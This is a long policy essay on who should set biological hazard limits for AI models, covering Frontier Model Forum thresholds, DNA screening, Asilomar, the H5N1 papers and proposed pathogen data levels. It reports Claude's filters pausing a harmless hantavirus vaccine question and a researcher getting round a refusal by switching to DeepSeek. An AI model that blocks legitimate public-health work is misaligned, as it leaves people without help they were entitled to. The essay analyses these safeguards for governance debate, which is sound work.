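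### The hantavirus outbreak

A mistaken refusal could matter most during an epidemic. According to an unconfirmed claim, Claude's restrictions obstructed staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. No CDC employee seems to have described such an incident publicly, and no major news organisation seems to have reported one.

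The outbreak itself is not in doubt. Warnock's letter to the US health secretary, *Warnock Letter to Sec. Kennedy about CDC comms re hantavirus* (2026), dates the first death to April 11 and the second to April 26. The letter's complaint that CDC experts were being obstructed is unrelated to AI. It refers to reports that political appointees had been "muzzling" the agency's communications.

CDC staff may not have had official access to Claude at the time. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reports that HHS, the CDC's parent department, cut off its employees' access before the outbreak, after President Trump declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Biotech, in *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*, that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini remained available. The ban arose from a political dispute, not concerns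 about biology. It is unclear whether it was still in force in April and May, but if it was, Claude's biology safeguards could hardly have hindered official work.

Some evidence suggests that the safeguards affected other people. In May, a user called pell reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that they had asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The system paused the chat and offered to continue with Sonnet 4, an older model. According to its notice, the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats". This is one person's report on a discussion forum, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happened. But the question was very general, so a public health worker with an ordinary account could plausibly have had the same experience.

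Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite Fable 5's rules, but the first two hantavirus deaths were only 15 days apart. A company that wants to help in an outbreak would probably do better to approve health agencies beforehand than to correct its classifier after the outbreak begins.

### Should companies have this job?

Several weeks is still fast compared with the 441 days the government took to replace its policy on dangerous research. Companies can also enforce a decision directly, because the question and the answer pass through their systems. And they see material a regulator wouldn't. A funding agency reads the application a scientist chooses to submit, whereas Anthropic saw earlier drafts and the instruction to keep some descriptions vague.

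A company may not know which biology is dangerous. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for relying largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risk and disclosing no independent assessment of that risk, although it had let outsiders examine a similar model for other risks. The pseudonymous blog post *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* accuses the company of misunderstanding how biology progresses, and argues that restrictions should rest on empirical data rather than imagined catastrophes. That would be a good rule for common accidents, but it is less helpful for an attack that has never happened and might kill millions of people the first time.

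Commercial interest is a more serious worry, and it can give a company reason to loosen its rules or to tighten them. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, as if all three were similar product features. A company that loses biologists as customers to a rival has a reason to relax its rules even if the risk has not fallen. Anthropic also has ambitions in drug development, and it decides which other laboratories can use its best model for that purpose. There is no evidence that it has turned anyone away to protect its own work, and it earns money from the laboratories it admits. But a regulator with the same interests would normally have to withdraw from the decision.

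Fear of liability pushes AI companies towards refusal, because a company might well be sued after an attack but probably wouldn't be sued over a vaccine that arrived six months late. One commenter under pell's post argued that AI safety is really about this fear. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic has repeatedly narrowed its safety margin since Fable 5's launch. Liability also gives a company a reason to consider people who would suffer in an attack but will never be its customers.

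In its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, the Pentagon argued that private corporations cannot dictate military operational command, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Biologists could similarly object that a company has no mandate to set conditions for their research. The usual reply is that a business may choose its customers, and a scientist who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. That reply works only if scientists have a less restrictive alternative, and the existence of one would make the company's boundary much less protective.

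In *Same Vaccine Question, Three AI Models, Different Answers*, a vaccine researcher describes turning to the Chinese model DeepSeek after another model declined a question. DeepSeek answered it and went on to help design parts of a vaccine. The researcher supports biosecurity safeguards but wonders whether this one reduced the risk or just sent a user to another system. The critic of Anthropic's biology policy thinks restrictions would delay access to frontier abilities by less than a year because of Chinese models. Even that delay could be useful if governments used it to improve DNA screening or vaccines, but Anthropic can't make them do so.

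The US government has sometimes overruled a company's choice of customers. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 because of export controls, and restored it to a set of US organisations only after officials approved. No comparable general requirement exists for biology. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the five cases, but said in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Gounder points out that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya request, or to tell anyone about it.

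## Can an industry body get rival developers to use one boundary?

AI companies could agree among themselves on what their models should refuse. A virologist would then get much the same answer from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and no company would lose customers by being more careful than its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place to reach such an agreement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has found that its members use roughly the same test for when a model becomes dangerous, but it hasn't got them to refuse the same questions.

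### A small body run by its members

The Frontier Model Forum describes itself in *Our mission* as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6), the part of the US tax code that covers business leagues. Its members fund it, and their representatives make up its board. Its *Annual Report* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. OpenAI alone has promised Britain's Biosecurity Lab many times that in credits. Most of the six board members had jobs in policy or public affairs, and none had a title that mentioned biology.

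The biology comes from a working group in which specialists from the member companies meet outside experts to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, experts review each paper before publication for information hazards and for attention hazards, the risk that showing concern about an idea directs ill-intentioned people to it.

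The group's first paper, in December 2024, sorted biological tests of AI models by method and subject. Papers followed in 2025 on how widely to share test results, on thresholds and on safeguards. The newest, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), covers AI agents that operate specialised biology software and sets no new threshold. It warns that agents might rebuild abilities that a tool's makers had filtered out, and that signs of misuse may be spread over many actions instead of appearing in one prompt.

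The Frontier Model Forum also manages a research fund that helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. If every company used the same test, outsiders could at least compare the scores. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement that lets members tell each other about attacks on their safeguards and about worrying AI abilities, including biological ones, but each company still decides for itself how to respond.

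### One test, six wordings

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the six members' published frameworks and finds that they use small variations of one core test. Under this test, a model needs closer assessment or stronger safeguards if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than the other resources they could use.

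This agreement has some substance, because the companies mostly chose to measure danger by what a model enables a person to do when they could have chosen other measures. One was the computing power that went into the model, which is easy to count but is a poor guide to biological danger. Another was a maximum probability of catastrophe, which would be more direct but which nobody knows how to estimate reliably. The brief treats the threshold mainly as a reason for more checks and safeguards, because information may not be enough to make a weapon without materials and a laboratory.

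The table shows how the members' wordings differed as of May 2025. Some of the baselines come from a longer report the Frontier Model Forum published the following month, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

| Company | What the model is compared with | Who gets the help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | other research and tools now public | someone who is not an expert in the subject | "material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably |
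| Anthropic | online resources of 2023 | people with a basic science or technical background, funding and up to a year | enough to "significantly assist" |
| Google DeepMind | no baseline in the threshold itself | an actor with few resources | "significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability to cause mass casualties |
| Meta | existing tools, including other advanced models | small cells of low or moderate skill | enough to succeed at complex laboratory work |
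| Microsoft | tools and information now available, including open-weight models | low-skilled, medium-skilled or expert, depending on the level | mostly "meaningful uplift" |
| OpenAI | tools of 2021 | a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful" assistance |

Companies can label the same person differently. Someone with a science degree is an example of a "medium-skilled" actor in Microsoft's framework, but might well be a novice in OpenAI's. Google's wording is about resources, so an expert virologist with little money might count as low-resourced.

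The verbs differ too. Anthropic counted help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, while Amazon required the model to enable someone to produce *and* deploy one. OpenAI's sentence was about creating a threat. A model that could only help people release a weapon they already had could therefore have met Anthropic's test but not the other two, at least if the companies meant the words literally.

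None of the six defined "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers "must still exercise judgment" about what these words mean, and that this makes companies hard to compare. It suggests that developers might agree on a definition later.

### What has changed since May 2025

Anthropic has since adopted new thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers the ability to help more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

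With this change, Anthropic divides the problem in a similar way to OpenAI. In the 2025 table, OpenAI's "High" level was already about novices and known threats, and its "Critical" level was partly about experts and highly dangerous new threats, while Anthropic's upper level was about state weapons programmes. But CB-1 still depends on the word "significantly", so it is not clear that the companies are any closer on how much help is too much.

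It is harder to tell whether all six have converged, because the other five rows of the table date from 2025 and companies revise these documents. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no newer brief on biology thresholds, so the industry had no updated comparison of its own.

The agreed test may also matter less than it did for the strongest models, because it is about novices and Anthropic now worries about sophisticated users as well. In 2025 the Forum found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people. Several companies also had thresholds for experts, but they had not settled on a common one.

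### The same results, two verdicts

Suppose a company tests a new model by giving beginners a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for a dangerous one. Their success rate is 10% with the tools of 2021, 15% with the online resources of 2023, 40% with everything public today (including other companies' free models), and 45% with the new model. The company has decided that a gain of 20 percentage points is significant.

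| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Gain in points | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 45% | 35 | yes |
| Online resources of 2023 | 15% | 45% | 30 | yes |
| Everything public today | 40% | 45% | 5 | no |

A company using either fixed baseline would have to strengthen its safeguards, while one using the current baseline could release the model without doing so, though neither had made a mistake or cheated. If "significant" meant 33 points, the answer would still be yes with the 2021 baseline but no with the 2023 baseline.

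Each kind of baseline has a serious weakness. A fixed baseline can flag a model that adds almost nothing to what anyone can already download. The careful company then has to add safeguards, while an attacker uses a model that is already available to download. Testing against a fixed baseline also becomes awkward, because a company using a 2021 baseline has to recreate that year's internet for its volunteers and keep them away from everything newer.

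A current baseline avoids this but allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If six models come out one after another and each adds 5 points to the success rate in the example, beginners go from 40% to 70%. No single model crosses the threshold, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. The fixed baseline is probably better for deciding whether to pay attention, since it at least shows that beginners can now do something they couldn't do before. The current baseline is more relevant to whether one company's refusal would make any difference.

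The Forum left the question open in June 2025. One approach it mentioned was for each company to be at least as strict as the rest of the field and to share enough about its safeguards for others to check. That would keep any one company from being less strict than the others, but they could still all become less strict together.

### Why a shared threshold doesn't produce shared refusals

When a model crosses a threshold, the company promises to add safeguards, and somebody then has to write the rules those safeguards enforce. The threshold offers very little guidance for writing them because it applies to the whole model, while refusals are decided one request at a time.

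Two companies could run the same tests, agree that their models significantly help novices, and add classifiers on the same day. One could then block all questions about immune escape while the other blocked only laboratory instructions for known weapons, and both would have kept their promises. The threshold concerns novices making something dangerous, so it doesn't apply to a vaccine group planning a study of viral evolution. It also doesn't account for benefits, so a company can't use it to decide how many vaccine developers to turn away in order to stop one attacker.

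This helps explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differed so much in Marshall and colleagues' tests. The companies also agree less on safeguards than they appear to. The Frontier Model Forum found that all six companies' frameworks mentioned training models to refuse and automatically monitoring requests and answers. Only some mentioned filtering the training data, unlearning or specially trained classifiers, and the frameworks did not specify which methods suited biology.

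A more useful agreement would cover examples. The members could try to sort a few hundred requests into tiers together, as Marshall and colleagues' specialists did. They would probably find many easy cases and some that remained hard, and a list of the hard ones would be valuable in itself. The Frontier Model Forum has been more ambitious in cybersecurity. By November 2026 it had issued *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which gives companies a common scale for rating the seriousness of failures in cyber safeguards. The scale doesn't determine what to block either, but it gets companies to judge the same cases by the same criteria.

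### What DNA companies managed to standardise

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem. A customer sends them a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA, so a careless company could ship part of a dangerous virus to a stranger. In 2009, several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening protocol.

Members compare each ordered sequence with a shared database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If there is a worrying match, a human expert reviews the order, and the company may ask the customer to explain the work. Members keep records and can report suspicious orders to the authorities.

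The protocol therefore standardizes much more than the Forum's threshold does. It gives members a common procedure for individual orders and a common reference list, though an expert still makes the difficult decisions. The protocol was nearly weaker, because in 2009 two suppliers promoted a cheaper check that relied on an automated list. A rival, mostly German association wanted people to examine doubtful matches. The cheaper check drew criticism, and the consortium's protocol included human review.

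But DNA screening is easier to standardise than the screening of conversations. A program can compare the sequence in an order with a database, and the buyer has to give a delivery address. A question about vaccine escape has no fixed wording, and the answer might be dangerous only when combined with several others. AI companies could borrow the customer checks and the human review, but they would have no equivalent of the database until they agreed on examples.

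The consortium has said that its members represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary body, but an attacker needs only one supplier outside it. Screening takes time and skilled staff, so a company that stays outside can charge less and deliver faster. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. When MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus as a test, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them, including consortium members.

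The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, after the industry had written its own. A 2024 policy would have required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen, but the May 2025 executive order on biological research sent that policy back for revision. In June 2026, people including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were still asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The protocol gave the government a workable model to copy, and most of the market followed it, but after 17 years many of its supporters think only a law can make the remaining suppliers screen.

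### The temptation to refuse less

An agreement could remove the commercial pressure to relax a boundary, as long as each company trusted the others to keep to the agreement. But customers notice refusals immediately, while it may take months for anyone to notice that a company has relaxed its rules.

The members planned for the possibility that another developer would use weaker protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company reduce its requirements if a competitor had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar clause, in which it promised to stay more cautious than the other developer and to argue for regulation. Google said that its protocols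 might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because some safeguards lose much of their value if only a few companies use them.

These clauses are reasonable for each company alone, but together they mean that the least careful developer with a comparable model can lower the other developers' standards to just above its own. That developer doesn't have to be a member of the Forum, and it could be in another country and unaware of its effect on American policy.

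### When cooperation becomes collusion

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If six companies that sell most of the best AI models agree to stop selling help with virology, they are jointly withdrawing a service that vaccine developers want to buy. Even an excellent motive is a weaker defence than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred American engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that they could not justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

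A joint rule against helping people build weapons would be much easier to defend, since there is no lawful market for that help. The risk grows as the rule extends to dual-use research. The Forum would also be safer publishing a standard and letting each company decide whether to follow it than having members promise each other that they will. Unfortunately, a voluntary standard would leave companies tempted to refuse fewer requests, while a mutual promise would remove that temptation.

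Sharing warnings about users raises the same problem. Anthropic told other AI companies about the accounts behind the chikungunya application. If each company then reviews the evidence and makes its own decision, this is ordinary security work. But if the companies agree to ban anyone that one of them bans, a single company's mistake could cut off a scientist who did nothing wrong from every leading model, and the scientist might have grounds to call the agreement a boycott.

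Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that companies need clear guidance on which security information antitrust and export control law allow them to share. His testimony was about cybersecurity, but the biology group has the same problem, and companies that are unsure of the law will tend to share less.

### Whom would a common rule protect?

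All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy advanced models at scale, to publish their safety guidelines, and to support the Forum financially for at least three years. These conditions are sensible for a serious safety organization, but they keep out small developers, universities and companies that don't accept the Forum's premise.

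The most important developers outside the Forum are Chinese. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, claims that they have much worse safety practices than American companies and tend to release their models' weights. It also says that Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, still lagged behind the American frontier. If this is right, a common rule among Forum members could restrict the most advanced help for as long as the members stay ahead, but it would do little about older abilities in models that anyone can download.

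Meserole points out that outsiders can catch up by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability without its safeguards. He wants governments to address this when companies do it at industrial scale and against the provider's terms. Public safety is a good reason for governments to act, but acting would also protect his members' investment, and the two are hard to separate.

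Private safety standards have protected incumbents before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a code that many American states and cities adopted as law. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this. An AI standard could also protect incumbents, even without a conspiracy. For example, a requirement to run a classifier on every conversation would shut out open-weight developers and suit companies that keep their models on their own servers. That might be the right requirement for a very dangerous model, but the companies that would benefit from it should not be the only ones writing it.

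The Forum can fairly reply that it has been careful not to claim too much. It has a policy against lobbying, publishes its disagreements along with its consensus, and has allocated more than $10 million for safety research and tests. Meserole argues that strengthening channels people already trust is faster than building new institutions, and speed may matter. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that a model with dangerous biological abilities could provoke an improvised response, in a field where risk is harder to measure than in cybersecurity. Companies that already share a vocabulary and know whom to contact at other companies would be better prepared.

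The Forum concluded in its June 2025 report that deciding how much risk to accept in return for how much benefit requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". It does not say that its members should make the final decision. This position is hard to reconcile with a board on which only the companies sit, unless the Forum's job is to supply evidence to someone else.

Three of the members now want a stronger body. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) says it is modelled on the US financial regulator for brokers and investment firms. The head of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, raised the charge of a "cartel". *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the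 companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that they are going ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027.

FINRA, the financial regulator, is a private body that its members fund, so it resembles the Forum in some ways. But most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees its rules. An AI company that disliked a biology rule from the new authority could resign and keep selling the same model.

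## Should biologists decide what biology is too dangerous?

Any company, government or standards body that writes the rules has to ask a biologist which laboratory steps matter, so it might be simpler to let biologists decide. They did something like this for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and it worked fairly well. The record on bird flu is less encouraging, because in 2012 a panel of experts read the same manuscript and could not agree whether it was dangerous.

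### For and against delegation

The best argument for letting biologists decide is that outsiders tend to misjudge which information is dangerous. A newspaper reader might be alarmed by the title of a paper on vaccine escape, while a virologist could see that most of the methods are routine and that one dull paragraph would save a competent laboratory a year of work. A rule written without that knowledge could easily block material that only sounds alarming and miss that paragraph.

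Scientists may also be more willing to follow rules that their peers wrote. *Pathogen Security* adds that guidelines are easier to update than laws, and reports that many policy makers and scientists think scientists are the best people to say which activities are intolerable.

One argument against letting biologists decide is that their grants and careers depend on the research they would be judging. They would also be judging colleagues, some of whom will later review their papers. And a biologist can know a great deal about how a virus spreads without knowing what a terrorist group would attempt, or how much risk the public should bear to get a vaccine sooner.

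In an interview, Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop a Dutch biosecurity code, doubted that life scientists spend "one second" connecting their results with weapons (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). He wanted them to be more aware of this connection, but didn't expect them to become security experts.

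*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* treats this as a standard problem of delegation. A government hands a decision to people because they know more than it does, which also makes it hard for the government to check their work.

### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared that it might cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that another biologist, Bob Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to friends and dropped the experiment. This is the best case for leaving such decisions to biologists, since hardly any official would have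 known enough to judge the risk.

In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can carry. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could continue with precautions.

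The meeting led to NIH safety guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the result a "remarkable success story". Institutions with NIH funding had to comply, and private companies complied voluntarily. The early fears proved greatly overstated, and the guidelines became looser in some areas as scientists learned more about the risks.

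The compliance is weaker evidence for peer-made rules than it looks, because universities would have lost money by ignoring them. The biologists at Asilomar also had reason to be strict with themselves, because others might otherwise regulate them. Michigan Public (2025) reports that lawyers at the meeting warned that less sympathetic people "would step in" if the researchers weren't careful. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a participant says that he was one of only four non-scientists taking part, and that their job was to explain how severely society would punish an accident.

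The guest list for Asilomar was narrow, made up mostly of American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). Berg seems to have largely chosen the delegates himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included opponents of genetic engineering, submitted a document, which most participants "just read and threw away", according to Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers. Nobody from the group attended, and one member said that inviting a single left-winger to a meeting of 150 would have been a set-up.

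The agenda was narrow too. David Baltimore, another organiser, said in his opening remarks that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. A working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out of the draft statement. The participants settled for saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

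Matthew Meselson, a leading molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon the American biological weapons programme, might have objected, but he wasn't at the meeting. Shortly afterwards, Baltimore said publicly that an international treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea. An official from the US arms control agency phoned to tell him that the 1972 convention already covered new biological weapons. By then, the Soviet Union had secretly begun to use recombinant DNA in its weapons programme.

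The Asilomar conference supports the case for leaving decisions to biologists, but mainly decisions about accidents, which they know more about than anyone else. AI developers draw a hazard boundary mostly to stop deliberate attacks, which the conference's organisers took off the agenda.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent theirs to *Nature*. NIH had funded both studies.

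The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting seats on the board for people from fields that include microbiology, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. In December 2011, the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

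Flu researchers then tried to regulate themselves. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. But they defended the research, and many scientists wanted the details published. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government asked the board to review both papers again, in revised form.

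NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the result of a closed two-day meeting in March. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. The majority thought that the revised papers were "not immediately enabling", that they could help people watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and that the benefits would be slow to arrive.

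That disagreement is a problem for the argument from expertise. The members had read the same text and questioned the same authors, yet disagreed about whether the text would help someone misuse the work in the near future, a technical question that specialists are supposed to be able to answer. The six dissenters included Michael Osterholm, who directed a centre for infectious disease research, and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Their expertise weakens an objection a flu researcher might raise, that the board contained too few flu researchers.

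Osterholm thought that flu researchers already had too much influence. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* describes a leaked letter in which he complained that the organisers had filled the March meeting with experts who did this kind of work and had an interest in the outcome. He had suggested disinterested scientists, but nobody invited them. Speakers claimed that the data would help flu surveillance, but no front-line surveillance workers were present. He called the classified security briefing one of the most useless he had ever attended. Relman told CTV News that the complaints were legitimate. Both men had lost the vote, so they were not neutral either. NIH had not yet replied when Maher's article appeared.

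The reversal may have had causes other than bias. The authors had clarified their papers, and the board had seen new unpublished data. Officials had also decided that redaction was impractical, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to send the missing details to the people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. Some members who voted to publish may have preferred a restricted version that was no longer available. AI companies are trying to offer this kind of restricted access to model answers through their trusted access schemes.

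### A Dutch code and a Dutch licence

Dutch officials had no law designed for the situation, so they used export controls and told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send the paper to an American journal. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that he planned to publish without one, and that the maximum penalty was six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

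Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre had received its licence and so had nothing to sue about. This left open whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Under European rules, that depended partly on whether the work was fundamental research, which was exempt. Fouchier said it was, although van der Bruggen recalled him describing it elsewhere as a way to find vaccines.

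Dutch scientists already had a biosecurity code of conduct, and Fouchier had sat on its advisory board. Van der Bruggen says that Fouchier used the code when he began the project and was convinced that his work complied. Van der Bruggen doesn't regard this as hypocrisy, because a code is meant to make people think and can't tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable. That is a fair defence of the code, but a classifier has to be built on judgments about particular cases, which the code couldn't provide.

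The Dutch academy of sciences proposed a small permanent commission to help scientists with security and political questions outside their competence. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) describes the aim as more clarity without more bureaucracy. The government declined in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and so weren't independent.

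### What protein designers promised

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed voluntary commitments governing their own work, and others joined later. They promised, among other things, to avoid research likely to cause overall harm and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

The promise about DNA is specific, and a colleague could check it by looking at invoices. It is also easy to keep, since many large suppliers already screen. The promise about harm is much vaguer, because the commitments don't specify which proteins are too dangerous to design or which abilities a model should lack. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. The signatories also declared that the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweigh the potential for harm, which may well be true, but they were assessing their own field.

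Peer pressure may matter more for biological design tools than for chatbots. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training a well-known protein-folding model would cost about $10,000, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. Academic laboratories and start-ups in many countries build such tools and often give them away. A regulator would struggle to find all of these developers, but many of them attend the same conferences, where their peers could influence them.

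### What the makers of Evo 2 left out

The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, set a boundary by excluding viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data. Euronews (2026) reports that they did so partly to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

The exclusion weakened the model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that Evo 2 performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses, and that leaving out viral proteins made the protein model ESM3 noticeably worse at virus-related tests. But when some members of the same team trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it got better at predicting related sequences it hadn't seen. The exclusion would therefore stop a casual user, but probably not a skilled one who can download both the model and the missing data.

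Nobody had told the developers what to leave out. Jassi Pannu told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the lack of expert-backed guidance leaves some developers "to make their best guess". Pannu co-wrote the data proposal and is also listed as an author of the Evo 2 paper.

### Five levels of data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to replace these guesses with Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), a shared scheme that sorts new pathogen data by what an AI model could be expected to learn from it.

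| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | anyone |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | users with managed access, whose activity is logged |
| BDL-2 | how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | users with accredited identities |
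| BDL-3 | how viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | users with approval for a particular purpose |
| BDL-4 | how variants from families with human pandemic potential outdo natural strains in spreading, causing disease or evading immunity | users who have also passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would bring their software to the data, and only checked results could leave. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there.

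A dataset moves up the scale if it covers a virus family that is more dangerous to people, links genetic sequences to what the virus can do, or includes variants that outperform natural ones. If the group behind the vaccine request collected only the genetic sequences of circulating strains, its data would probably belong in BDL-1. If it also measured how well each strain evades the vaccine, the data would move to BDL-3, and measurements on variants that evade it better than any known natural strain could reach BDL-4. Under the proposal, governments would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, and would revise the levels regularly.

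The people who proposed the scheme are mostly scientists, but they don't want scientists to run it alone. They argue that NIH has often overseen the research it funds and delegated the details to local committees that were not objective enough. They call complete self-regulation "likely inappropriate" for this kind of data and ask Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics.

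The board would write the rules. The scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which the federal policy of July 2026 doesn't cover.

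### Objections to the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues complain that earlier US policies forced scientists to decide whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define each of their own restricted levels. They acknowledge that the board would have to make the definitions more objective by naming virus families, types of data and quantities, so most of the difficult decisions have yet to be made.

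The scheme also treats measurements of what a virus does as more hazardous than plain genetic sequences, which depends on an assumption about how models learn. The authors point out that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this became common. *From capability uplift to capability governance* raises the related problem that new abilities can emerge when someone combines data, models and other tools. Two datasets that each deserve a low level might be hazardous together.

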